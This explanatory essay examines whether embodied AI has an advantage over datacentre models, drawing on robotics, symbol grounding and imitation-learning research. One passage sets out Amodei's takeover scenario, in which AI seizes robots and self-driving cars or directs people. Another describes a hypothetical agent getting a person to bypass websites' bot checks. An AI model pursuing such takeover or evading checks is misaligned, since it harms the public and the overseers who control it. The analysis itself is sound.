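# Does physical embodiment give AI systems an advantage over models in datacentres?

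## What does it mean to compare embodied AI with models in datacentres?

In artificial intelligence, embodiment means having sensors and actuators through which a system perceives and changes the physical world. A robot arm with a camera is embodied, whereas a chatbot runs in a datacentre, a building full of networked servers and specialised chips, and only takes in and sends out data. Roboticists have argued for decades about whether a system without a body lacks something that more computing cannot supply. The argument now matters for forecasts too, because some people who build AI expect very large numbers of systems without bodies to do much of the world's scientific and technical work soon.

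Suppose, for example, that a restaurant owner asks a model trained on everything ever written about cooking to run the kitchen. People can have quite different reasons for doubting that this will work.

### Models, agents and robots

The cooking model starts out as a general-purpose model, which here means a large model trained mostly on text, code, images and video, and not built specifically for robots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers make one. They first collect and clean an immense number of examples from the internet, then use them to pre-train the model. The model is a network of simple processing units, and each connection between units has an adjustable strength, called a weight. When the model makes a mistake on an example, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Repeating this over billions or trillions of examples takes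 weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, either with further examples of the work they want (supervised fine-tuning) or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning). A leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. The model does no physical cooking during this process, so whatever it learns about cooking comes from people who cooked and then wrote about it or filmed it.

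An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by acting, observing the result and acting again. Developers turn a model into an agent by adding software, called scaffolding, that gives it tools such as a memory, a web browser and control of a computer. As an agent, the cooking model could order the fish, draw up the rota, monitor the fridge temperatures on a dashboard and message the sous-chef when one drifts. It needs no body for this work, since a person could do it from a laptop in another city.

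A robot that runs on a learned model has sensors, usually cameras; the model itself; a low-level controller, which turns the model's output into signals for the motors; and actuators, the motors and grippers that move things. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, explains how Google's RT-2, announced in July 2023, controlled a robot. The model received an instruction and a picture from the robot's camera, and output a short string of numbers giving a target position and angle for the gripper and how far to open it. The robot moved its arm a few inches towards the target, the camera took a new picture, and the cycle repeated. Moving a can across a counter might take dozens of cycles. Google named this kind of system a vision-language-action model, or VLA, meaning a model that takes camera images and instructions, outputs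 robot movements, and is trained partly on robot data. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, puts the timescale of motor control at milliseconds, of choosing the next movement at tens of milliseconds, and of deliberating about the task at seconds.

### The country of geniuses in a datacentre

*Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, contains a well-known forecast about AI without a body. Amodei describes "powerful AI", which he sums up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The model would be "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", including biology, programming, mathematics and engineering. It would have every interface available to a person working remotely, and could carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks without supervision. The computing resources used to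 train it could then run millions of copies, which could work separately or together. Each copy would absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei based that range on the systems of the time, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps twenty.

Amodei also defines the system as having no physical embodiment beyond a computer screen, though it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and could in theory design robots for its own use. It can also give directions to people. His AI biologist, for example, would run experiments by operating laboratory robots or by telling humans which experiments to do, as the head of a laboratory tells graduate students. Amodei allows that the response time of the physical world may slow such systems down, and he counts it among several factors that limit what intelligence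 can achieve.

He repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered on 26 January 2026 and described as a sequel. The first essay was about benefits and this one is about dangers. It asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027 and taking ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. (The same sentence has AI systems operating hundreds of times faster than humans, so the ten is either a cautious figure or a loose one.)

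This time Amodei addresses the lack of a body directly. He calls it the best possible counterargument to the idea that such a country of geniuses could take over the world, but gives reasons for not relying on it. The geniuses could take control of existing robotic infrastructure, such as self-driving cars. They could also speed up robotics research or build a fleet of robots. And they may not need a physical presence, since people already get a great deal done through others they have never met. These replies are short, and much depends on how many capable robots exist to be taken over, how long new ones take to build, and how many people would follow the geniuses' instructions, all of which he leaves open.

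### Where a robot's model runs

Embodied AI and models in datacentres overlap a good deal, beginning with their training. Google made RT-2 by taking PaLM-E, a model that already handled language and images, and training it further on robot data. To get that data, the company built three test kitchens and bought 13 robots. Over 17 months, human operators steered the robots through more than 130,000 small jobs, such as opening drawers and putting objects in them. This data taught RT-2 how to move the robot's arm, but much of what made the model impressive came from its earlier training on language and images. When told to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, the robot carried it to her photograph, although Lee reports that the robot data had never included her.

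RT-2 was also too big to run on the robot's own computer, so Google ran it in a datacentre and sent its commands to the robot over the network.

*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* describes three arrangements that engineers now choose among: shrinking the model until it fits on the robot, running all of it in the cloud, or dividing the work between the two. Large models are a reason to use the cloud. OpenVLA, a widely used open model, has about 7 billion parameters (also called weights), while one action predictor small enough to run on board in real time has 7.4 million. But a round trip to the cloud averages about 100 milliseconds, which is too long for fast movements, so some designs divide the work. In *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a large model in the cloud plans from a slightly old picture, and a small module on the robot combines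 that plan with the current picture to choose the movement.

A robot can also use a server in the same building. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) compared a robot's own computer with more powerful servers reached over WiFi, and found that the best server answered up to about three times faster, even with the network delay included. It also cites earlier work in which running the model on board cut battery life by up to 45%. The balance may shift again, since *VLA-HWBench* (2026) notes that better chips are making on-robot operation increasingly feasible. These are ordinary engineering questions about delay, power and cost, and we can infer very little from the computer's location about what the system knows or can do.

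A datacentre model can also control a robot temporarily. In *VIA*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2026) connected Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two agents sold mainly for writing software, to a simulated robot arm and a real mobile robot. The agents were unmodified and had no robot training. They moved a virtual gripper on a screen until its position looked right, then told the robot's gripper to follow. Most tasks cost a few dollars per success. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) has since described other general-purpose agents as outperforming specialised robot models. Chain of Thought's *Can a language model actually control a robot?* (2026) reports on a low-cost example, a 3D-printable robot dog that takes spoken instructions through Google's Gemini models and a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer.

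*RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) lets researchers test their models on ten robots of four types over the internet. A user's model runs on the user's own machines, requests camera images from a robot and sends movements to its queue. Yakefu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check what is controlling the robot, so a user could in theory cheat by having a person do it. *RoboArena* (2025) similarly connects models on remote servers to robots in many laboratories. Changing bodies is even easier in simulation. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) lets the same agent operate a single arm, a pair of arms or a humanoid, but a simulated robot is not fully embodied because it has no physical world to change.

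People who say that embodied systems have an advantage may mean that these systems have learned from physical experience, rather than only from records of other people's, or that they can act physically when they need to. RT-2 had both features, even though its computer was in a datacentre. Claude Code in the Stanford experiments could act physically but hadn't learned from physical experience.

### Three claims about bodies

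Arguments for embodiment usually conflate the claims that a body is necessary for understanding, for learning, and for getting things done. Each claim needs different evidence. If the cooking model answered every question about heat and fat correctly, that would count against the claim about understanding, but not the claim about getting things done, because the model still couldn't cook the restaurant's food.

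The claim about understanding is that intelligence, or real comprehension, requires a body. On this view, the cooking model can state the temperature at which sugar caramelises and describe the smell, but its words connect only to other words. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* gives a current version, in which intelligent behaviour emerges from the interactions of an agent, its body and its environment. It traces the idea back to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued that competence could come from perceiving and acting in a situation, without an elaborate internal model of the world. Some who hold this view would say that attaching the cooking model to a robot is not enough. *Embodied AI in Machine Learning* (2025) calls today's AI-powered robots only "weakly embodied" and argues that they inherit some of the problems of the old symbolic AI, which manipulated symbols according to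 rules. Such a critic would not accept RT-2 as a test of the theory, whether it succeeds or fails.

Even if all this is true, a kitchen manager who understands nothing, in the philosopher's sense, may still send out good food by relying on competent cooks, and diners judge a kitchen by its food. The country of geniuses can also be judged by its results. Amodei uses "intelligence" to mean a general ability to solve problems, so the claim about understanding weakens his forecast only if the lack of understanding leaves the system unable to solve some problems.

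The claim about learning is narrower. It holds that a body supplies training data and feedback that a system cannot get any other way. Cooks know how dough should feel under the hand and when food is about to burn, but most have never written it down. This is tacit knowledge, which people use in practice but often cannot put into words. Companies are paying to collect something of this kind. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a worker, Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee through a robot to train humanoids. This shows that someone thinks the data is worth buying, but not that the skill is impossible to learn without it.

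Someone who accepts only this claim might say that the cooking model understands browning well but lacks practice, like a food chemist on a first shift in a kitchen. Not every copy would have to practise, because copies of a model share their weights, and what one group of robots learns in training can be passed on to millions of instances that have never worked in a kitchen. If the claim about learning is right, the geniuses would start with gaps in their skills, and how long the gaps lasted would depend on how much physical experience it took to fill them.

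The claim about acting is that an AI needs a body to do things and to experiment. The cooking model may know everything about soufflés, but it cannot put one in the oven, and it cannot find out that the new oven runs hot until somebody bakes something in it. Nobody disputes this, but people do disagree about whether the body has to be the AI's own and whether enough bodies are available. A model could run a kitchen through its staff, as many head chefs do while hardly cooking themselves. Some of the work needs no human cook, and the machine that does it need not understand the food. *Cooking robots recreate dishes of master chefs as AI perfects recipes* (China Daily, 2026) describes a robot in the Chinese city of Changsha that makes a plate of chili fried pork, a Hunan dish, in just over two minutes, with AI controlling the heat, timing and seasoning.

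Someone who accepts only the claim about acting can accept the geniuses' intelligence and training, but expects them to spend much of their time waiting for physical equipment to become available. Amodei partly agrees. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he writes that humans will probably keep an advantage in the physical world "for a significant time", so a human economy may continue to make sense even a little after the country of geniuses exists.

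## Can a model understand the physical world without a body?

The idea that understanding needs a body is much older than language models. In the 1960s and 1970s, many AI researchers hoped to build intelligence out of explicit facts and rules, such as "knives are sharp" and "cups hold liquid". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that this could not work, because people understand ordinary things through practical involvement with them, as creatures with bodies, needs and purposes. A cook who reaches for a knife doesn't first consult a description of knives. A list of everything the cook relies on would never end, because each rule would need another rule about when to apply it.

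Part of this objection no longer applies, because nobody writes such rules for a neural network. It learns patterns from examples, including patterns that people have never put into words. But a model that has read every cookbook still has no practical involvement in cooking, since it has never needed to cut anything.

### How words get their meaning

Harnad (1990) raises a related worry about words in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. He considers systems that manipulate symbols, such as marks on paper or states of a computer, by rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. People can interpret the symbols as standing for horses or chess moves, but the rules work the same way whether or not anyone does. Harnad asks how the symbols could mean something to the system itself.

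Harnad gives the example of a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains one unfamiliar string of characters with others, and looking those up leads only to more. Someone who already speaks a language might eventually succeed by drawing on that language and on experience of the world, as people who decipher ancient scripts do. Someone with no first language would never learn what the characters mean. Harnad calls this the symbol grounding problem. Grounding is the link between symbols and the things outside the symbol system that they stand for.

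Harnad's proposed solution starts from the senses. To tell two horses apart, we need something like internal copies of the shapes that horses cast on our retinas. To recognise a horse as a horse, we also need to have learned which features of those shapes distinguish horses from donkeys and anything else we might confuse them with. The word "horse" then names whatever we recognise in this way. Once some words are grounded like this, others can be grounded through description. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, but has never seen a zebra, can learn the word "zebra" from the phrase "striped horse".

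Grounding symbols in Harnad's sense requires sensory input and a way to learn categories from it, but not a body. Harnad thought neural networks were a natural candidate for the learning. A model trained on captioned photographs has both, though it has never moved. A photograph of a horse also comes from a real horse, much as the image on a retina does. Harnad's argument therefore supports giving a system sensors more clearly than it supports giving it a way to act on the world.

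A model trained only on text is closer to the person with the dictionary. In *Language writ large* (2025), Harnad writes that ChatGPT and similar models completely lack sensorimotor grounding (a connection to things through sensing and moving). To explain why they perform so well, he suggests that some of their apparent coherence and depth may come from constraints inherent in human language at scale. Not everyone agrees that grounding matters so much, even for people, and *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) treats the question as open.

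Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages well enough to impersonate one of the islanders in ordinary chat after cutting the cable. Then the other islander, facing an angry bear, asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't give a useful answer because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

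The octopus has a much harder task than a language model because it has overheard only two people. A model has read survival manuals and many stories about bears, and would probably give sensible advice. Bender and Koller could reply that the advice still comes from people who have handled sticks. That is true, but it wouldn't make the advice less useful to the islander. We can test models to find out whether people's writing contains enough of what they know about sticks for a model to answer a question that nobody has asked before.

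### What models learned from text

In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a test of this kind in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. If you put an object such as a phone on a table and push the table, the object moves too. LeCun argued that this is too obvious for any text to explain, so even a far more powerful text model would never learn it. Within about a year, OpenAI's chatbots were correctly saying that the object would move.

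LeCun's mistake was probably to assume that a model can learn only what some text states explicitly. A model could infer that objects move with the table they sit on by reading about waiters carrying glasses on trays, or people shifting a desk with the lamp still on it. Still, one correct answer is weak evidence of general physical understanding, and this question soon became so well known that later models may have read the answer.

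Researchers have also looked inside models for traces of the physical world. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared how models trained only on text represent colour words with a standard chart of how people perceive colours. Colours that look alike to people tended to have similar representations in the models. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, mention a similar, more recent result in which language models reproduced people's associations between colours and adjectives.

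Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used the internal activity of Llama 2, a text model made by Meta, to work out roughly where places are and when events happened. They did this with probes, which are small, simple models trained to estimate a quantity from a larger model's internal activity.

Text evidently contains a good deal of information about how the world looks and is laid out, and models learn some of it. Probing a model cannot establish whether it uses this information when it answers a question. The information also came originally from people with bodies. Ciaccio and Rinaldi ask how deeply sensory experience is embedded in language, and point out that if language already encodes a lot of it, the boundary between linguistic and embodied knowledge becomes blurred. A text model would then have learned indirectly from people's bodily experience.

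### Why some researchers still think a body is necessary

Roboticists tend to start from behaviour instead of words. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes mobile robots that operated without supervision in ordinary offices. Each robot ran several activities in parallel, each connecting perception directly to movement.

Brooks supported this approach with an argument from evolution. Life spent about 3.5 billion years developing the ability to sense, move and survive, whereas people have had expert knowledge of the kind found in books for only a few thousand years. He inferred that seeing and moving around in a changing environment are the hard part of intelligence, and that formal problem-solving is comparatively easy.

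This has held up well as a prediction about difficulty. Language models were writing software and proving theorems while robots still struggled with housework. But the same history is evidence against the idea that a system must master physical skills first. Language models skipped that step, presumably because they could learn from the writing of people who had inherited the results of that evolution.

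Oren Etzioni had already objected to Brooks on other grounds. In *Intelligence without Robots*, he argued that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, even for studying complete agents in real environments. Operating systems and databases are real environments too, and experiments in them cost much less.

The idea that intelligence needs a body still has many supporters. *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets*, a post from a Brown University robotics laboratory, compares language models to very sophisticated calculators for words. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) attribute the current limitations of chatbots to the lack of a body and an apparent lack of awareness. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) report on an August 2025 workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers. They hypothesise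 that embodiment is necessary, but perhaps not sufficient, for general intelligence. Their main reason is that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents, humans and other animals, all have bodies. They write that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and that a body may be the key to the "actual" kind.

These examples show that a body is compatible with intelligence and may suggest that it helps, but they cannot show that it is necessary. Every agreed example of intelligence is also made of living cells, yet Fellous and colleagues do not conclude that intelligence needs living cells. Their definition of embodied systems includes simulated ones if they have a body with physical constraints, exchange signals with their surroundings through sensors and actuators, and keep an identity over time. A simulated animal in a simulated forest, running in a datacentre,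 could therefore count as embodied.

Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *Position*, use "embodied" even more broadly. They argue that only embodied agents, which live in the world and learn by interacting with it, can achieve true understanding. But they count an intelligent network router as embodied, because it senses the traffic on its network, adapts to it and influences it. They also expect that future personal assistants built on language models could be embodied agents "within a symbolic realm". If a router counts as embodied, a coding agent that runs programs and reads the error messages presumably does too. Understanding may still require embodiment in this broad sense, but that requirement no longer separates robots from models in datacentres.

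Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) say in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* that current models lack both external embodiment, which is interaction with the world, and internal embodiment, which is the continuous monitoring of one's own internal state. People monitor their internal state when they notice that they are hungry, hot or tired. A version of the paper appeared in the journal *Neuron* on 1 April 2026, according to *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world* (McNulty, 2026).

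Kadambi and colleagues argue that people use their bodies even to understand "Where is the salt?" at dinner. The listener keeps track of their own position, knows how a hand grips a salt shaker, and realises that the speaker wants someone to pass it. Models, they say, have none of this and merely "label and classify". The difference may be real, but it doesn't show up in the answer, since any current chatbot can explain that the question is a request.

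Their visual example is better evidence because the models did fail on it. A point-light display uses a few dots to mark out a human figure, which people recognise easily. Google's Gemini 2.0 failed to recognise the figure even when the researchers exaggerated the positions of the limbs, and one model mistook the dots for a constellation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better. But UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body.’* reports that even the best models tested failed when the image was rotated by 20 degrees.

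UCLA Health attributes people's success to a lifetime of bodily experience, but it also mentions that newborns, who have had hardly any, can recognise the figure. If evolution gave them the ability, training might give it to a model. Kadambi and colleagues themselves expect more training and better architectures to help, and Gemini improved between versions without having a body. Both versions are now old, so the test is weak evidence of what the best current models can see.

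The argument about internal states concerns behaviour more than understanding. Marco Iacoboni, one of the paper's senior authors, told UCLA Health that a system without internal costs has no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors. The researchers suggest giving models persistent signals that track states such as uncertainty, confidence and processing load. McNulty reports that these signals need not copy human biology. They would be software variables, so developers could add them to a model in a datacentre without building a robot.

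### The reply that grounding does not need a body

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) agree with Harnad that grounding is necessary but deny that it requires a body. They define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world. They treat grounding as a consistent, causal link between symbols and things in a reality outside the symbols, which can be digital. For example, an agent that deletes a file and then finds it missing has learned something about what "delete" refers to.

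There is no agreed definition of intelligence, so Ma and Narayanan collected five established ones. These range from one in a 1958 book on measuring adult intelligence to François Chollet's 2019 proposal that intelligence is how efficiently a learner turns experience and prior knowledge into new skills. Ma and Narayanan argue that an agent would satisfy all five definitions if it had motivation, could predict what it would perceive, understood causes and learned from experience. They then ask whether each property needs a body.

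Motivation means preferring some states of the world to others, given a goal. A system that only manipulates symbols has no basis for such a preference, so motivation needs grounding. Some biologists and neuroscientists would say that it also needs a living body, because goals come from the drive to survive. Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is just a long and difficult goal in a changing environment, and that goals could be equally demanding in a sufficiently complex digital environment.

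In their view, prediction does not even need grounding. Language models learned from the statistics of text to predict human language well enough to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation.

To understand causes, a model must interact with an environment that has consistent rules as well as make predictions. Ma and Narayanan point to language models that performed better because they learned to use software tools. Whether an agent can learn things by acting that it can't learn by observing is a separate question, but the environment it acts in could be software.

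To learn from experience, an agent must be able to tell better states from worse ones and find its way to the better ones. Telling them apart requires grounding, as it did for motivation. Reinforcement learning is a method for reaching the better states. Programs have used it to teach themselves chess and Go at a superhuman level by trial and error, without needing a physical board.

Ma and Narayanan illustrate the result with an imaginary agent, a language model on a server with files for memory, tools it writes itself and access to the internet. Its task is to make a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It might sell code fixes or data processing, build small programs that customers pay to use, compare the returns and expand whatever works best. A cooperative person transfers the money and gets past the checks that websites use to block bots, but every idea has to come from the agent.

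Ma and Narayanan's argument that intelligence does not need a body is stronger than their argument that it needs grounding, and the first is the one that matters for the present question. Their four properties are jointly sufficient for intelligence, so they only have to show that an agent without a body could have all four. To show that grounding is necessary, they would have to rule out other routes to intelligence, which a list of jointly sufficient properties cannot do.

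Even this claim depends on the definition. One of their five definitions, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, measures an agent's ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments". Kitchens, building sites and hospital wards are environments, so an agent that can't do anything in them has a narrower range than one that can. When Ma and Narayanan discuss physical intuition, they use a more convenient definition, in which intelligence is mastery of the agent's own environment. That may be a reasonable way to use the word, but an agent whose environment is software could then count as intelligent while knowing nothing about the physical world.

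Grounding has the same limit. An agent that has only worked with files can connect the word "delete" to its own experience, but not the word "dough". It could still read about dough, but that raises the earlier question of how much text and pictures can convey.

Ma and Narayanan answer an objection they trace to Dreyfus, that the real world contains more information than symbols can express. They point out that digital samples can reproduce a continuous signal exactly if the sampling rate is high enough, and that human senses have limited resolution. Combining text with other kinds of input can convey still more. This is a good answer for sight and sound, which cameras and microphones record easily. It helps less with touch, such as how dough resists the hand, because a high sampling rate is only useful if someone has recorded the sensation.

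They also make two large concessions. First, although physical intuition may in theory be learnable without a body, as when AI systems learn about gravity from visual input alone, this is extremely inefficient, and embodied experience may be the only tractable way. Second, artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied systems, because a rich and consistent simulated environment is so hard to create. Both concessions are compatible with the view that a body is unnecessary in principle, but they matter more for forecasting, which depends on what is practical and what comes first.

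The second concession may be too generous. Nobody had to create a simulated environment for the money-making agent, because the internet already exists. If Ma and Narayanan are right that such an agent would be intelligent, the difficulty of simulating the physical world is no reason to expect the agent to arrive later than a robot.

### Comparing models' ratings of words with people's

Psychologists have tried to measure what models miss. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, used two sets of word ratings on various scales, one from 829 people and the other from 3,500. They gave four models (OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini) roughly the same instructions and had each rate about 4,442 words four times.

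The scales covered 18 features. Six measured how much people experience what a word refers to through a given sense, counting sensations inside the body as one sense. Five measured how much they experience it through actions of a given body part, such as the hand or the torso. The other seven, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to imagine, were not tied to a particular sense or movement. Xu and colleagues then checked whether each model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with one another.

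| Kind of feature | Example for the word "flower" | Comparisons in which the model did as well as a person |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | How exciting is it? | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | How much do you experience it by smelling? | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | How much do you experience it with your torso? | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six successes on sensory and motor features. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, tested only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It reports correlations between the models' ratings of words and people's, where 1 means they put the words in the same order and 0 means there was no relation. Both models scored above 0.90 on how good or bad a word's meaning is, but on actions of the foot or leg, GPT-3.5 scored 0.38 and GPT-4 scored 0.58.

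We would expect this pattern if text conveys feelings and values well, sensations less well and movements worst. But the test measures how closely a model matches people's reports about their experience, not how well it predicts the way things behave. A model could be wrong about how much people associate flowers with their torsos and still correctly predict that a flowerpot will break if it falls off a balcony. A good match doesn't always require experience, either. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with little or no sight represented colour concepts much as sighted people do.

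Xu and colleagues could also roughly test what images add, because GPT-4 and Gemini had trained on images and text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained on text alone. If images help, the gains should be largest for features closely associated with vision, such as ease of imagining, and smaller for others, such as taste. The results fit this pattern. How closely a feature is associated with vision explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and about 26% in Gemini's over PaLM. In the earlier version, the correlation for the visual feature rose from 0.27 with GPT-3.5 to 0.76 with GPT-4. Results for touch improved too, although neither model had a sense of touch.

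However, GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways that OpenAI has not disclosed, so images may not explain the whole difference. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, also accepts images, but its ratings for the visual feature had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, no better than guessing (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026, *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*).

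Wu and colleagues then tried to close the gap without giving the model any new senses. They trained it further on people's ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on a set of 1,572 words. They calculated how similar each pair of words was based on the model's ratings, then did the same with people's ratings. The correlation between the two sets of similarities rose from 0.192 to 0.724 after the training. Its taste ratings improved least, perhaps because most words have so little to do with taste that their ratings hardly vary.

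Some of the results suggest that the model learned more than how people use a rating scale, although that may be all it learned. Training on Dutch ratings raised the score for English words to 0.577, and the model also got better at judging movements, even though the Dutch ratings covered only the senses. But when the researchers trained it on the same kind of information in a question-and-answer format, its ratings improved far less, and for five of the 11 features they did not improve at all. So the knowledge, if it is knowledge, did not carry over well from one task to another. Still, a few thousand human ratings produced much of the improvement that one might have expected to require a body.

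The most recent comparison, *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026), suggests that models have more information about human experience than they include in their answers. It tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on abstract words such as "justice". Theories of grounded cognition hold that people understand even these words partly through sensations, emotions and social life. In the main experiment, the models gave four associations for each of 293 nouns, as people had done in an earlier study. The researchers sorted the answers into sensations and movements, internal states and emotions, social matters, and purely verbal associations.

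In the listing task, the models produced more verbal associations than people did and fewer internal states and emotions. They also tended to give each kind of answer for different words than people did. The best model's correlation with people was only 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people, and larger models were not reliably better. A single person would also fall short of 0.97, because averaging over a group removes individual quirks. When Chlapanis and colleagues instead asked the models to rate words directly on 14 features, the best model reached 0.76, compared with about 0.87 for people, and larger models did better. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78% of the human level when rating and 32% when listing.

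Chlapanis and colleagues think more text may not close the gap in the listing task, and they found that training on images did not close it. They also tested some models before post-training, and these versions were moderately closer to people, so part of the gap may come from how developers teach chatbots to talk.

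## Does acting teach what reading and watching cannot?

The studies of word ratings measured how much of people's physical experience gets into text. But even a complete and accurate record of what people did can mislead a learner about what would happen if it acted differently. This gives advocates of embodiment another argument, which is more about learning than understanding.

### Observing a grip and choosing one

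Suppose that the cooking model learns how to pick things up from a kitchen's records. Half of all the objects are slippery, like wet glasses, and half are dry. The staff can see and feel the difference, so they grip hard on 90% of the slippery objects and on only 10% of the dry ones. They drop slippery objects 60% of the time with a soft grip and 30% with a hard one. For dry objects the figures are 10% and 5%. (It is a clumsy kitchen.) Over 2,000 objects, we would expect these results:

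| Object | Grip | Times picked up | Times dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery | Hard | 900 | 270 |
| Slippery | Soft | 100 | 60 |
| Dry | Hard | 100 | 5 |
| Dry | Soft | 900 | 90 |

A hard grip halves the risk of dropping an object, whether or not it is slippery. But suppose the staff recorded only how they gripped each object and whether it fell, and not whether it was slippery. A soft grip would then look much safer in the model's data, because the staff dropped 150 of the 1,000 objects they gripped softly and 275 of the 1,000 they gripped hard.

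Statisticians write P(Y|X) for the probability of Y in cases where X happened to be true. Here P(drop | hard grip) is 27.5% and P(drop | soft grip) is 15%. These probabilities are good for making predictions about the staff but a bad guide to choosing a grip. If you hear that the chef gripped something hard, it is more likely to have ended up on the floor, because it was probably slippery.

To choose, the model needs P(Y|do(X)), which is the probability of Y when someone sets X, regardless of whatever would normally have decided it. Setting a variable oneself and observing what follows is an intervention. If the model tossed a coin before picking up each object, half of the objects it gripped hard would be slippery, instead of 90%. The drop rates would then be:

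P(drop | do(hard grip)) = 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%

P(drop | do(soft grip)) = 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%

So the records are misleading, because slipperiness is a confounder, meaning that it influences both the grip and the outcome. Two million records of the same kind would only increase the model's confidence in the wrong answer.

The model could get the right answer without touching anything if the staff had recorded which objects were slippery. It would calculate the drop rates for slippery and dry objects separately, then average them according to how common each kind is, which is the same calculation as above. The records would also be enough if one cook had chosen grips at random and written down the results. They mislead because they omit the confounder and contain no experiments. Such records are quite likely in a real kitchen, since people notice slipperiness by touch but rarely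 write it down.

### How a copier's mistakes add up

The model could try to avoid questions of cause and effect by doing what a skilled cook does in the same situation. This is called imitation learning, and engineers train many robots this way. One problem is that skilled cooks seldom get into a beginner's difficulties, so their demonstrations seldom show how to get out of them.

Suppose a learner copies an expert on a task of T steps, and makes a mistake with probability e at each step while it is in the kind of situation the expert demonstrated. A mistake may lead to a situation that no demonstration covered, where further mistakes are much more likely. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the average number of mistakes can be of the order of e × T². With e = 0.01 and T = 100, that comes to 100, which would mean getting every step wrong. The average need not be that high; it is about 37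 if the learner gets every step wrong after its first mistake. Someone who answers 100 unrelated questions with the same error rate gets one wrong on average.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposes a remedy called DAgger. The copier first learns from demonstrations, then attempts the task itself. The expert says what they would have done in each situation the copier got into. The copier adds these answers to its training data, learns again from all the data so far, and makes another attempt. Because the copier now learns from its own mistakes, the extra cost is of the order of e × T, or 1 in the example. This assumes that the expert could recover from the copier's mistakes within a few steps, so correction helps much less when a mistake can't be undone, such as dropping an egg.

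Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and on *Super Mario Bros.*, and it outperformed earlier methods on both. The system learning by imitation had to act to improve, but it acted only within video games and didn't need a physical body.

Copying can go better than this even without correction. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the gap between the copier's performance and the expert's can grow only in proportion to T if training penalises the copier according to how low a probability it gave the expert's action. Developers train language models with the same penalty. The result assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that the copier is capable of matching the expert exactly, and that it can apply what it learns at one step to other steps. Without such assumptions, the gap can again grow in proportion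 to T², and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no method can avoid this, even one that can consult the expert throughout.

Movement is harder to copy than text because a robot chooses positions and forces on a continuous scale, so it will nearly always differ slightly from the expert. A model that writes or plays chess picks from a fixed list of words or moves and can often match the expert exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that these small differences can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that settles down by itself after a disturbance. Their proof uses two physical systems that look identical in the demonstrations. The expert's way of keeping one steady would destabilise the other, so whatever the robot learns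 from the demonstrations, it will fail on one of them.

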